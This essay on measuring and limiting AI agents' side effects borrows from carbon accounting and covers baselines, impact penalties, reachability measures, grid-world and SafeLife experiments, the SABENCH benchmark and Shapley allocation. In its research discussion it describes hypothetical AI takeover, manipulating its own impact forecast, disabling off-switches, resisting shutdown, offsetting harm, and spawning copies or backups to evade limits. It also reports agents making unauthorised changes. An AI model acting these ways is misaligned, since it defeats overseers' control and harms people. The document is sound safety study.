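The attributional account uses the grid average and assigns the assistant 15 kg of carbon dioxide, which the bench would have caused anyway. Everything in that account happened inside the laboratory, so an assistant whose designated domain is the laboratory appears to have stayed within it. But the assistant's booking changed only one item in the table, the delay, which happened outside the laboratory.

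The supply of bench time is fixed, at least in the short term, so the analyst should look for the user most likely to be displaced, who may not be the next person in the queue. That user might be the one with the smallest budget if the laboratory charges for the bench, or the one with the lowest-ranked project if it ranks projects by importance. The hospital team might also move to a second laboratory and displace a student there. The displacements continue until somebody finds an idle bench or gives up.

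Over several years, the result could be different. Suppose the laboratory buys another bench whenever unmet demand reaches 100 hours a week. If the assistant needs its 10 hours every week, they have about a one in ten chance of triggering the purchase, by the same reasoning as for the house lights. The expected effect is 10 more hours of bench time each week, with the electricity and manufacturing that go with it. The hospital team then gets its time back, though perhaps too late for the antibiotic.

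A rule that confines the assistant to the laboratory is meant to stop it from changing things outside, so the rule has to account for changes. An attributional account leaves out the hospital's delay, however precise the account is. The rule therefore needs consequential accounting, which requires deciding what would have happened without the booking.

Auditors can check the attributional account much more easily, by comparing the booking calendar with the bench's log and electricity meter. To check the consequential account, they would need to know what the hospital team would have done, and the assistant could influence the answer if it supplied the estimate. Without obviously lying, it might predict that the antibiotic test would have failed anyway, or assume that the team could easily find another bench.

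Consequential accounts also allow negative entries. If the assistant displaced a wasteful experiment, it could count the avoided waste as a benefit that offsets a harm elsewhere. A limit on the net total would then allow unlimited interference with the outside world, as long as the assistant recorded enough benefits to offset it. Keeping the two accounts separate, as the GHG Protocol proposes, would prevent this. The designers could limit recorded use in one account and harmful changes in the other, with no credits transferred between them.

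For a resource with a fixed number of units, the attributional account provides one useful bound. An assistant that books 10 hours can't directly take more than 10 hours from other people, so a limit on its bookings also limits how much time it displaces, though not how much that time mattered. Losing 10 hours might delay an antibiotic by three weeks or force somebody to repeat an experiment that had already worked.

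The booking system can supply some of the missing evidence if it saves every request it refuses or moves. Auditors could then see that the hospital team had asked for the hours, but would still miss anyone who saw the full calendar and never asked. The designers could also avoid most of the estimation by letting the assistant book only hours that are still free shortly before they begin. The assistant would then displace almost no one, like the greenhouse that uses heat the steelworks would otherwise have to cool off, and auditors could check that it followed the rule by looking at when it made each booking. In a laboratory that is always full, the assistant would seldom get any time unless a person decided that its work should come before someone else's.

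This method works for the bench because its calendar shows whose requests were refused. If the assistant buys a scarce reagent on the open market, the buyer who goes without could be anywhere in the world, and there is no list of refused requests. Auditors would have to estimate the effect with a market model, as researchers did for corn ethanol, and their estimates could vary just as widely.

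## Choosing the baseline for an AI system's impact

An account of the assistant's booking depends on a forecast of what the hospital team would have done with the ten hours. Most measures of an AI system's impact depend on a similar forecast. They are consequential accounts, because they compare the world that results from the system's actions with a baseline, a world in which the system acted differently or never ran. Designers have to choose that baseline. A poor choice makes the result of a product study misleading. It does more damage in an AI system's objective, where it gives the system a reason to change the world until it resembles the baseline.

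### A penalty for changing the world

Armstrong and Levinstein write the objective of a low-impact AI as

U = u − μR.

"Low Impact Artificial Intelligences" describes an AI that tries to maximize U = u − μR, where u is its score for the task, R is the impact penalty, and μ is the weight given to that penalty. The baseline is a world in which nobody ever managed to switch the AI on. To give that world a real probability, the paper suggests sending the start signal through a wire that an unstable gas has a tiny chance of interrupting. It acknowledges that people who found the AI still off would probably try again, so the baseline world might soon contain a running AI.

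The blog post *Domesticating reduced impact AIs* describes an early form of the penalty that makes the comparison in the future instead. A "master" AI writes the code for a "disciple" AI, and 30 minutes into the experiment a random process determines, with equal odds, whether the disciple receives the code and starts. R measures how much the later world differs between the two cases. A commenter pointed out that people might act differently if they learned that the disciple had made a paperclip. To prevent this, the AI could make the paperclip and then carefully take over the universe so that nobody found out. A reply argued that the AI would foresee its own takeover, so R would include it. The commenter answered that the AI could accept a small enough penalty.

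Setting μ is harder than it looks. Suppose an AI has three possible plans, with these invented scores.

| Plan | Task score u | Impact R |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Careful work | 0.5 | 10 |
| Takeover | 1 | 15 |

The designers start with μ = 0.1, at which both active plans score −0.5 and the AI does nothing. They then lower μ in small steps, hoping to reach a value at which the AI works carefully. But the takeover beats doing nothing once μ falls below about 0.067, while careful work does so only below 0.05. At μ = 0.06, for example, careful work scores −0.1 and the takeover scores 0.1. So the AI goes straight from doing nothing to taking over, however small the steps are.

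Armstrong and Levinstein warn of such a jump, which might come after a million harmless steps. They suggest capping u and choosing a task on which the AI can easily get close to the cap. If careful work scored 0.95 in the example, it would be the best plan for any μ between 0.01 and 0.095. But they also think some tasks may have no safe setting. If people notice that the AI has done something, the news might affect economic policy or the development of later AIs, so even the most careful useful action could have a large R.

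### Three baselines and a conveyor belt

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau et al., 2018) compares three baselines against which to measure an agent's impact. The starting state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began. The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted. The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action.

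They illustrate the differences with a conveyor belt. The table shows what an agent would tend to do with each baseline.

| Situation | Starting state | Inaction from the start | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vase will break when it reaches the end of the belt. The agent earns a reward for taking it off. | Takes the vase off and leaves it there | Takes the vase off, collects the reward and puts it back | Takes the vase off and leaves it there |
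| The belt is carrying sushi to a hungry diner. The agent only has to walk past. | Takes the sushi off the belt | Leaves the sushi alone | Leaves the sushi alone |
| The agent can put an unbroken vase on the belt to get it out of the way. | Pays a penalty when the vase breaks | Pays a penalty when the vase breaks | Pays no penalty for the breakage unless it looks ahead |

The starting state baseline makes the agent responsible for every change, whatever causes it. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so the agent stops the diner from eating it. Outside a simulation, people and natural processes change things constantly, and an agent with this baseline would have a reason to stop them.

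Using inaction from the start as the baseline solves that problem, because the diner eats the sushi there too. But the vase breaks in that baseline, so an agent that rescues it makes a lasting difference. Suppose the agent earns 50 points for the rescue and loses 1 point for each step in which the vase is whole but would have been broken had the agent done nothing. If the vase would have broken with 15 steps left, an agent that keeps it safe finishes with 35 points. An agent that rescues it and then puts it back, so that it breaks three steps late, finishes with 47.

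Stepwise inaction penalizes the agent once for each action, when it takes it, and the agent gains nothing by putting the vase back. Its weakness is that it misses delayed harm. If the agent puts a vase on the belt and the vase breaks two steps later, doing nothing at that later step would not have saved it, so the baseline already includes the broken vase.

An agent can correct for this by using a model to compare two futures, one that follows its action and one that follows doing nothing. It takes no further action in either future. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) object that such an agent could consider a jump but couldn't plan its landing. Likewise, if the laboratory assistant models itself turning a heater on and then doing nothing, it has to count a fire that it would actually prevent by turning the heater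 off. Lindner and colleagues suggest modeling what the agent would really do next.

Doing nothing is also a dangerous baseline for some jobs. If the driver of a car on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes. Krakovna and colleagues note that an agent with the stepwise baseline would therefore not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car. Using inaction from the start as the baseline has the same problem if the agent takes over from a human driver when the car is already moving. Likewise, an assistant that cools a dangerous reaction would not be penalized for ruining equipment that a fire would otherwise have destroyed.

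### Cancelling a total

Arbital gives a much worse example of offsetting than the vase. An AI that has to cure cancer with as little impact as possible might try to leave the world's death rate unchanged. It would then cure the patients and kill enough other people to keep annual deaths where they would have been.

Arbital also describes stasis incentives, which are reasons to hold the rest of the world to its expected course. The AI might edit its programmers' minds so that they behave as they would have if it had done nothing. It might spread across galaxies to keep everything outside human bodies in its expected state. It might build a system to control the weather so that its later actions could not disturb it. These interventions would be enormous, but they could reduce the measured difference from the baseline.

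Carbon offsets use similar arithmetic. A factory that emits 1,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide can report net emissions of zero if it pays a landowner to preserve trees that hold another 1,000 tonnes. Since carbon dioxide spreads through the whole atmosphere, the payment can cancel the factory's contribution to warming if the landowner would otherwise have cut the trees down. But it does nothing for the neighbours who breathe the factory's soot. A net total of zero is even less informative about deaths, because the AI kills different people from those it cures.

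Accountants can avoid this by recording gross changes instead of net ones. If the AI saves 1,000 people and kills 1,000 others, the net change in deaths is zero and the gross change is 2,000. Comparing total deaths with a baseline of inaction from the start gives the net figure. A stepwise inaction baseline gives something closer to the gross figure, because it penalizes the agent for saving the first 1,000 people and again for killing the others.

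A gross account also has a drawback, because it gives the agent no credit for cleaning up. Lindner and colleagues repeat an example in which an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. An agent that uses stepwise inaction and looks ahead is penalized for the vase as soon as it opens the door. Closing the door doesn't reduce that penalty, so the agent may leave it open.

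Lindner and colleagues conclude that designers need a baseline under which the agent reverses the steps it took on the way to its goal, such as opening the door, but leaves the results of achieving the goal alone. If the designers have a causal diagram of the task, they could forbid the agent to interfere with anything that follows from the goal. This works only when the task has a clear point of completion, which a job such as running a laboratory lacks. An alternative is to keep rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays done, so that it gains nothing by undoing it. But then the agent has a reason to resist being shut down, since it would lose the later rewards.

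Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, suggest that the agent choose a plan for a fixed period and compare the result with doing nothing during that period. This gives it a reason to close the door after going through it, but not to reverse changes it made long ago, which other people may since have relied on. The laboratory assistant would clean the bench after an experiment, but it wouldn't withdraw a drug candidate that another team had begun to test. The penalty would still not cover harm that appears after the period ends.

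### Measuring the distance from the baseline

The agent also needs a measure of how far the world is from the baseline. The simplest option is to penalise it if it can no longer get back to the baseline state. But that penalty reaches its maximum as soon as the agent breaks one vase, so breaking another ninety-nine costs nothing extra. To fix this, Krakovna and colleagues introduced relative reachability, which measures how many possible states the agent has put out of reach:

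d = (1/N) × the sum over all states s of max(reach(b, s) − reach(c, s), 0).

Here N is the number of states, b is the baseline state and c is the current state. In the simplest version, reach(c, s) is 1 if the agent can get from c to s and 0 if it can't. Their worked example has two vases that the agent can break but not repair, which gives four possible states.

| Current state | Can reach: both whole | Can reach: only vase 1 whole | Can reach: only vase 2 whole | Can reach: both broken |
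|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both whole | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only vase 1 whole | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Only vase 2 whole | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both broken | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If both vases are whole in the baseline and the agent breaks vase 1, it can no longer reach two of the four states, so d = 2/4 = 0.5. If it breaks both, d = 3/4 = 0.75. The score also depends on the baseline. If vase 2 would have broken without the agent, leaving only vase 1 whole, a state with only vase 2 whole scores 0.25 instead of 0.5.

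Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, use goals in place of states. In their method, attainable utility preservation, the agent pays for changing how well it could pursue a set of other goals:

penalty = the sum over all goals i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could collect for goal i if it took action a in state s, and ∅ stands for doing nothing. The agent's objective is its task reward minus λ × penalty/scale. The scale is the sum of Qᵢ(s, ∅) over all goals i, and λ has the same role as μ.

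In the two-vase example, suppose the other goals are keeping vase 1, keeping vase 2 and having both in pieces. For simplicity, each goal counts as 1 if the agent can still achieve it and 0 if not. All three are possible at the start, so the scale is 3. Breaking vase 1 rules out one goal, and dividing that by the scale gives 1/3. With λ = 0.67, the value Turner and colleagues used, the agent loses 0.22 points, so it will walk around the vase unless the detour would lose it more than that. It would lose 0.45 points for a single action that broke both vases.

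The vertical bars in the formula mean that the agent is also penalized for gains in ability. Turner and colleagues wanted this because an agent that disables its off-switch can pursue almost any goal for longer, and a penalty for losses alone would never discourage it. The agent still has to look far enough ahead for the penalty to be large. Suppose it will shut down unless it disables the switch within two steps, and one of its other goals is worth 1 point for every step it stays on, with each step worth 0.996 times the one before. Disabling the switch now is worth 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250 points. Waiting one step is worth 249, only 1 point less, because the agent could still disable the switch on the next step. If the agent instead compares disabling the switch with the shutdown that would follow from continued inaction, the difference is 250.

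Penalising gains also discourages useful ones, as Krakovna and colleagues concede. The formula also has a loophole because it covers only what the agent itself can do. Naiff and Goel report Armstrong's argument that an agent could build a second agent without the same restrictions, or persuade a person to act for it. The assistant's contractor is a similar case, since the assistant's own abilities may hardly change while the contractor does the work.

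Both measures compare particular states, so chaotic systems such as the weather are a problem for them too. Lindner and colleagues expect that in such systems, an agent that predicts consequences well would either do nothing or, if the penalty were weaker, act almost without restraint. They suggest comparing probabilities instead, as Armstrong and Levinstein's coarse-graining does, but in 2021 they knew of no working method based on this idea.

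### Experiments in small worlds, 2018–2020

Krakovna and colleagues trained simple agents in grid worlds with a few squares and objects. Each agent trained for 10,000 rounds, and the results are averages over 20 repetitions. A score of 1 meant the behavior the designers wanted, and 0 meant the unsafe alternative. These results are for a version of relative reachability that gives less weight to states that take longer to reach.

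| World | No penalty | Starting state | Inaction from the start | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 0.8 | 0 | High | High |
| Vase | 0.98 | High | 0 | High |
| Box that can get stuck in a corner | 0 | High | High | High |

In the sushi and vase worlds, the wrong baseline was worse than no penalty. An agent without a penalty had no particular reason to touch the sushi, but the starting state baseline gave it one. The high scores are also partly due to how the researchers set the weight of the penalty. They tried eight values between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that scored best on a safety measure the agent couldn't see. Designers of a real system would have no such measure to tune against. If they did, they could put it in the objective.

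Turner and colleagues tested attainable utility preservation in five grid worlds, using 30 randomly generated goals. The agent had to avoid pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, returning a rescued vase to a conveyor belt, and stopping a pallet on its way to somebody. It passed all five tests with stepwise inaction as the baseline, a model of future steps, and a penalty for both gains and losses. They then changed one of these choices at a time. With the starting state as the baseline, the agent stopped the pallet and disabled the off-switch. With inaction from the start as the baseline, it put the vase back on the belt. When the penalty covered only losses, it disabled the off-switch.

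None of the random goals described the side effects, and in a simpler version of the method as few as five goals were enough. Turner and colleagues took this as evidence that an action which interferes with one goal tends to interfere with many. They were also more hopeful about setting the weight, λ, because it seemed that designers could lower it until the agent became useful. A range of values worked in their grid worlds, but the agents there could only move in four directions or stand still, so they could do nothing equivalent to the takeover that makes lowering μ dangerous.

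*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. The first agents trained on it performed their tasks well but caused large side effects. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) then tested attainable utility preservation in SafeLife, using a single auxiliary goal that a neural network generated from 100,000 steps of random exploration. The paper scored side effects by how far the green patterns at the end of a run differed from those that would have formed without the agent. The table compares the results with those of an otherwise similar agent without a penalty.

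| Task | Side effects | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Create gray cells | 28% as much | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% as much | Similar |
| Create gray cells among more green ones | 63% as much | Lower |
| Create gray cells while yellow ones appear at random | 39% as much | 11% higher |

In a separate set of runs on the first task, the agents caused just over half the side effects and earned 98% of the reward, so the exact figures vary between runs. The researchers also tested the agents in the same worlds they trained them in. When they raised the weight of the penalty far enough, the agent stopped moving.

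The starting state was a good baseline only when nothing changed without the agent. In two of the three tasks like this, a plain penalty for any difference from the starting state reduced side effects more than this method did, although it also reduced reward somewhat. In the task with random yellow cells, the agent with the plain penalty wandered about and usually earned no reward.

### Side effects of language-model agents

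Recent tests of language-model agents mostly avoid the problem of forecasting. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces SABENCH, a set of 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task has a list of the changes the user has authorised. A program replays the agent's actions and flags any change not on the list, apart from minor bookkeeping. If an agent replies to a customer as asked but also comments on a linked internal ticket, the comment counts as an unauthorised change.

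Each of the 11 models ran once on each task, for 2,211 runs in all. The models made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. Most of these changes followed ambiguous requests, such as a request to forward "Alice's email" when two emails matched. The models were supposed to ask what the user meant, but in 38.8% of these cases they made a change without asking. On tasks with clear instructions, 4.1% of successful runs still included an unauthorised change.

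A model's success rate was a poor guide to how often it made unauthorised changes. DeepSeek V3.2 achieved the goal in 87.6% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 88.1%, but DeepSeek V3.2 made unauthorised changes in 23.9% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%. Several of the models tested already have successors. In a smaller study of three models, a rule requiring confirmation cut unauthorised changes by 52–71% but lowered task completion by 13–17 percentage points.

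In SABENCH's simulated office, nothing changes unless the agent changes it, so the starting state and inaction from the start are the same baseline. This makes the test easy to audit, and closer to an attributional account than to an impact penalty. It uses a record of the agent's actions to attribute changes to the agent, and does not count their consequences. An email to the wrong customer counts once whether the customer deletes it or sues. Someone also has to judge which changes are authorised. Three outside reviewers checked a sample of flagged changes and reached a clear majority on 78 of them. They agreed with the program on 72 of those 78, and remained divided about other changes in the sample.

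Other work focuses on whether an action can be reversed. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes labels that mark a software tool as read-only or destructive, though the labels are only advisory. It also mentions POLAR, a 2026 system that blocks actions that are hard to reverse. Blocking these actions is a rough practical counterpart to reachability that avoids the impossible task of listing every state of the world. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) apply a penalty modelled on attainable utility preservation to language-model agents and adjust its weight during use, which suits harms that people can tolerate observing a few times.

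### What a baseline assumes about human values

Turner and colleagues point out that each baseline depends on an assumption about where good conditions come from. The starting state makes sense as a baseline if people have already arranged the world as they want it. Inaction from the start makes sense if events would normally produce good conditions. Stepwise inaction allows for people and other processes that keep adjusting to what the agent does. Lindner and colleagues trace the appeal of impact penalties to the idea that people have generally arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. That idea is plausible for the furniture in a dining room but much less plausible for a cancer ward. A commenter on *Domesticating reduced impact AIs* asked whether the whole approach was an attempt to build status quo bias into an AI.

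The way we measure distance from the baseline also depends on values. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for each kilogram of waste, compared with a baseline in which the plant is idle. If one process releases 100 kg of oxygen and another releases 10 kg of poison, the AI prefers the poison. Changing the penalty's weight doesn't fix this, because the poison always has the smaller mass. The penalty would also discourage the AI from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even if it found a free way to do so. The impact assessment phase of LCA avoids this mistake by converting kilograms into harm, though someone still has to choose how much weight to give each kind of harm.

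Naiff and Goel accept that a measure of impact has to reflect what people care about, but they think it requires less agreement than a full account of human values. They argue that Gandhi and Hitler would have agreed that invading Poland was a major event, though not on whether it was good. To be cautious, designers could also count an action as high-impact if anybody considers it so. That would help with large, obvious actions, but it wouldn't settle which baseline to use when the world is already changing for the worse.

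LCA analysts state which alternative they are comparing a product with, and careful ones repeat the calculation with other alternatives, as researchers did with fuel prices in the simulations of Swedish electricity. Doing the same might help here. *Task Success Is Not Enough* includes such a test, in which counting only changes visible outside the organisation cut the overall rate from 15.2% to 7.6%, but the large differences between models remained. The comparison between models is therefore more reliable than either percentage.

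Suppose a freezer in the laboratory holding 100 tissue samples breaks down overnight. If the assistant did nothing, 80 would thaw. It moves as many as it can to another freezer, and only 10 thaw. Its designers have limited its impact to 25 samples.

| Baseline | Samples thawed in the baseline | Difference from the actual 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 0 | 10 |
| Inaction from the start | 80 | 70 |
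| A competent technician on night duty | 30 | 20 |

The assistant is within its limit under two of the baselines and far outside it under the third. An auditor who sees only one of these figures could easily draw the wrong conclusion. An auditor who sees all three can tell that the result depends on whether rescuing samples should count as impact, which is a question for the laboratory's managers. The technician baseline resembles a suggestion by Lindner and colleagues that experts could design a safe default policy for jobs in which doing nothing is dangerous. They add that this takes time and isn't always possible.

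In this case, the assistant can't stay within its limit by every baseline. Staying within 25 of the starting state means letting at most 25 samples thaw, while staying within 25 of inaction means letting at least 55 thaw. Because these two baselines are 80 samples apart, no outcome is within the limit of both unless the limit is at least 40. The faster the world changes by itself, the further apart they get. When an action is within the limit by one baseline but not the other, it is therefore more useful to have the assistant consult a person than to prohibit the action.

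Putting a new baseline in an agent's objective changes what the agent does, unlike recalculating a laptop's footprint, which doesn't change the laptop. Designers therefore have to let the agent plan or train again to find out whether it now blocks the sushi or breaks the vase. They can also keep some baselines out of the objective and use them only for audits, as the SafeLife researchers did when they trained their agent with stepwise inaction and scored it against the undisturbed world. An agent has no reason to put the vase back to satisfy a score that plays no part in its training. This protection weakens if the designers keep retraining the agent until it passes the audit, because the audit then helps select its behavior.

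A baseline also requires a forecast, and the agent shouldn't be the only one to supply it. Naiff and Goel warn that an agent that estimates its own impact has a reason to alter its model of the world until its impact looks small. If the assistant had predicted that only 15 samples would thaw without its help, its rescue would have counted as a difference of 5 instead of 70. A technician could prevent this by recording the freezer's temperature and the expected losses before the assistant moves anything.

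## Dividing an effect among several causes

Only one assistant was on duty when the freezer broke down. If two had moved the samples together, auditors would also have had to decide how much of the result to attribute to each. LCA practitioners face the same question whenever one process makes several products. *System Expansion and Substitution in LCA* (Heijungs, Allacker and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a refinery that makes gasoline, diesel and kerosene together. An analyst studying gasoline cars needs to know how much of the refinery's pollution to count. Practitioners use the term "allocation" for dividing a shared effect.

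### One furnace, two products

The ISO standards give an order in which analysts should try the possible solutions. *A method for allocation according to the economic behaviour in the EU-ETS* (Habert, 2012) applies this order to blast furnaces, which make iron and, as a by-product, slag that can replace some of the cement in concrete.

1. **Subdivide the process.** Slag needs treatment before it can go into cement, so analysts assign all the emissions from that treatment to the slag. This doesn't help with the furnace itself, which makes both products at once.
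2. **Expand the system.** The analyst studies iron and slag together, so there is nothing to divide.
3. **Divide by a physical relation**, such as mass or energy.
4. **Divide by some other relation**, such as economic value.

Suppose a furnace emits 1,500 kg of carbon dioxide while making 1,000 kg of iron, which sells for $0.38/kg, and 250 kg of slag, which sells for $0.08/kg.

| | Iron | Slag |
|---|---|---|
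| Mass | 1,000 kg | 250 kg |
| Sales | $380 | $20 |
| Emissions divided by mass | 1,200 kg | 300 kg |
| Emissions divided by sales | 1,425 kg | 75 kg |

A kilogram of slag is therefore responsible for 1.2 kg of carbon dioxide if emissions are divided by mass, and 0.3 kg if they are divided by price. If ordinary cement emits 0.8 kg per kilogram, a builder seeking the smaller footprint would avoid slag under the first rule and buy it under the second. Habert cites an earlier study in which division by mass made such by-products look much worse than cement, and calls this unreasonable because using them reduces emissions. Division by price gives a more sensible answer here, but the answer changes with the market. If the price of slag doubled, its share would rise from 75 kg to 143 kg even if nothing changed at the furnace.

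Expanding the system can mean two things. An analyst can widen the functional unit to 1,000 kg of iron plus 250 kg of slag and report 1,500 kg of emissions for both. This needs no extra data, but it gives no figure for slag alone. Alternatively, the analyst can subtract the emissions of whatever the by-product replaces, which Heijungs and colleagues call substitution. Under a European concrete standard, 1 kg of slag counts as 0.9 kg of cement, so the slag replaces 225 kg of cement and avoids 180 kg of emissions. That leaves 1,320 kg for the iron. Heijungs and colleagues complain that a 2020 amendment to ISO 14044 in effect recognises only substitution, and they want the standard to list both methods under separate names.

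Some practitioners prefer not to divide an effect at all. De Saxcé (2015), in *Avoiding “system expansion”?*, calls division "inherently normative" and warns that it can mislead because it cuts off part of the product system. The furnace example supports calling division normative, since the furnace's chemistry gives no reason to divide by kilograms rather than dollars.

### Credits for recycling

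Either industry can claim the 180 kg that the slag avoids as an avoided-burden credit. *The sustainability footprint of steelmaking by-products* (Birat, 2011) calculates that using slag in place of cement saves 0.24 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel or 0.64 tonnes per tonne of cement, depending on the allocation method. Both figures describe the same saving. If the steelmaker takes the credit and the builder also treats the slag as waste with no emissions, their reports add up to 1,320 kg, although the furnace emitted 1,500 kg.

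Recycling can lead to the same double counting. Suppose a tonne of steel causes 2,000 kg of emissions if made from ore and 500 kg if made from scrap. A car contains a tonne of steel made from ore, and a recycler later melts that steel down for a bridge. Total emissions from making the steel for both are 2,500 kg.

| Rule | Car | Bridge | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off | 2,000 kg | 500 kg | 2,500 kg |
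| Substitution | 500 kg | 2,000 kg | 2,500 kg |
| Circular Footprint Formula, A = 0.2 | 800 kg | 1,700 kg | 2,500 kg |
| Substitution for the car, cut-off for the bridge | 500 kg | 500 kg | 1,000 kg |

The cut-off approach (unrelated to cutoffs for small flows) assigns each product the footprint of the process that made its steel. Substitution gives the car a credit of 1,500 kg for supplying scrap, so it assigns the bridge a footprint as if its steel came from ore. The Circular Footprint Formula, which the European Commission recommends, divides the credit according to a number A, where A = 1 gives the cut-off result and A = 0 gives the substitution result. In the last row, both products receive the full credit, so 1,500 kg goes uncounted.

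Rossi, Iraldo and Niero (2026), in *Unlocking the LCA recycling modelling dilemma in steelmaking industry*, report that the Commission's method sets A at 0.2 for metals in final products but recommends 1 for intermediate products such as steel billets. Environmental Product Declarations, a separate labelling scheme, require the cut-off approach. Anyone who adds up figures from different schemes could easily get the result in the last row. Rossi and colleagues don't consider any of the approaches wrong in principle. They compared them on 475 batches of steel and found that substitution gave more variable results because it is more sensitive to what is in the scrap. They suggest the cut-off approach for public comparisons and substitution for engineers who want to learn from the variation.

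A recycling credit also depends on future recycling that may never happen. The car gets its 1,500 kg credit when it is new, perhaps fifteen years before anyone would melt it down.

### Sharing out a model's training

Developers train an AI model once, and its users may then send it billions of requests. The simplest way to share the training emissions is to divide them by the number of requests the model answers in its lifetime. Bashir and colleagues explain why the ISO procedures don't help much with this. Dividing the emissions according to a physical measure would require knowing each company's share of all requests, which nobody can observe if anyone can download the model. Dividing them according to economic value would require revenue figures that companies won't disclose. Expanding the system doesn't work because the products that companies build on the model don't substitute for one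 another.

If every company that uses Meta's Llama 3 reports the full training emissions, they are counted thousands of times, but if each company leaves them to another, they aren't counted at all. Bashir and colleagues mention three possible conventions, none of which the industry has adopted: only the original developer reports the emissions, the developer publishes an amount of emissions for each download or request, or each company declares a fraction of the total and explains its method.

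The number of future requests is unknown too. The retired models that Bashir and colleagues list lasted between 13 and 25 months, depending largely on when something better came out. Suppose training emits 500 tonnes and the developer expects a billion requests, so it assigns 0.5 grams to each. If a rival's model makes this one obsolete after 400 million requests, the developer will have assigned only 200 of the 500 tonnes. Bashir and colleagues recommend revising the rate every quarter or year and recalculating it at retirement from the actual number of requests, which here would give 1.25 grams per request.

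Training makes up a larger share of the emissions per request when a model has few users. For one large model with a narrow boundary, Bashir and colleagues estimate this share at 94% with 10 million requests a day and 2% with 10 billion. They consider the choice of boundary the main source of variation in the training figure for little-used models, and forecast error the main source for heavily used ones. The energy a request takes also varies, about sixfold within one model and more than 25-fold between types of task. Dividing training emissions by processor time would be fairer, but processor time is harder to forecast.

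A developer could therefore appear to meet a limit on training emissions per request by predicting enough requests, then find when the system is retired that it received too few and had been over the limit all along. A limit on the training run's total emissions avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on a predicted number of requests.

### Two agents and one harm

Training emissions have a known total and a single source. Harm from several AI agents can be harder to divide, because what one agent adds may depend on what the others do. Suppose two AI laboratory assistants each leave a gas valve open, and the gas from either valve is enough to ruin all 100 samples in the room. If we measure each assistant's effect by the number of samples that would have survived without it, each effect is 0, because the other assistant's gas would still have ruined them all. Now suppose the two gases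 are harmless separately but corrosive when they mix. All 100 samples would have survived if either assistant had been absent, so each effect is 100 and the sum is 200.

The Shapley value gives shares that always add up to the actual total. To calculate it, imagine the agents joining one at a time, record how much harm each one adds when it joins, and average the results over every possible order:

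share of agent i = the average over all orders of v(earlier agents and i) − v(earlier agents).

Here v is the harm that a group of agents would cause by itself. If either gas is enough to cause the harm, the first agent to join adds 100 and the second adds 0. If the harm requires both gases, the first adds 0 and the second adds 100. In both cases, each agent's average over the two possible orders is 50.

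| Measure for one assistant | Either gas is enough | The harm takes both gases |
|---|---|---|
| Difference it makes if the other is present | 0 | 100 |
| Difference it makes if the other is absent | 100 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 50 | 50 |

*Scaling Shapley Energy Attribution to Large LLM Batches* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists four conditions that only the Shapley rule meets together: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable members get equal shares, a member that never adds anything gets nothing, and a member's shares of separate effects add up to its share of the combined effect.

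Each assistant's Shapley value is 50 in both cases, but removing one assistant saves every sample in the second case and none in the first. A safety team would want to know about this difference, which the equal shares don't show.

Another way to assign blame is to compare an agent's behavior with the best it could have done, rather than with its absence. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021) defines an agent's marginal inefficiency as the improvement it could have made by acting as well as possible while the others acted as they did. If either gas alone is enough, closing one valve changes nothing, so this measure is also 0 for each assistant. The paper defines marginal inefficiency for groups too, and for the pair it is 100.

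### Calculating Shapley values

The Shapley value already has a practical use in dividing energy among AI requests. Providers process many requests in a batch, but the chips report only the total energy. At each step, the chip reads the model's weights once for the whole batch. Luo and colleagues found that this shared part took between 11% and 90% of the energy, depending on the workload.

Measuring exact Shapley values means running every possible subset of the requests separately, which takes 255 runs for eight requests and about 4.3 billion for 32. In one batch of eight, Luo and colleagues compared the exact values with a division by tokens, the short pieces of text by which providers usually charge. Dividing by tokens assigned 356 joules to a request with a long prompt and a short answer, but its Shapley value was 127 joules. They then derived a shortcut that assigns each request its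 own energy plus an equal part of the shared energy at every step it takes part in. For batches whose requests started together, the shortcut's error was 0.4–4.3%, compared with 13.4–61.3% for division by tokens.

In another application, *Deep Learning-Accelerated Shapley Value for Fair Allocation in Power Systems* (2025) extends the calculation of responsibility for carbon emissions from dozens of entities to thousands, within a five-minute window.

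The energy shortcut works because engineers can measure how a chip's energy use depends on the requests it handles. To divide a harm among 32 agents, auditors would need to estimate what each of the 4.3 billion possible groups of those agents would have done, and each estimate would need a forecast like the one for the freezer.

A share also depends on who else takes part. When Luo and colleagues moved 32 requests from a batch of 32 to a batch of 256, the requests' shares fell to between 29% and 86% of their earlier size. That is reasonable for an electricity bill, but it would be a loophole in a limit on harm. If ten assistants each open a valve that alone would ruin all 100 samples, each one's share is 10 samples. A limit of 10 per assistant would then allow them to ruin all 100, and one assistant could get the same result by starting nine copies of itself.

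### The backup agent and the laser

Arbital describes two AIs that are each ready to take over the other's work, which affects the accounts in the same way as two open valves. Arbital credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing the problem, and adds that an agent might create it by building its own backup. Building the backup seems to have little impact, because the pair will do only what the agent would have done alone. From the next task on, each can report almost no impact, because the other would have done the work anyway.

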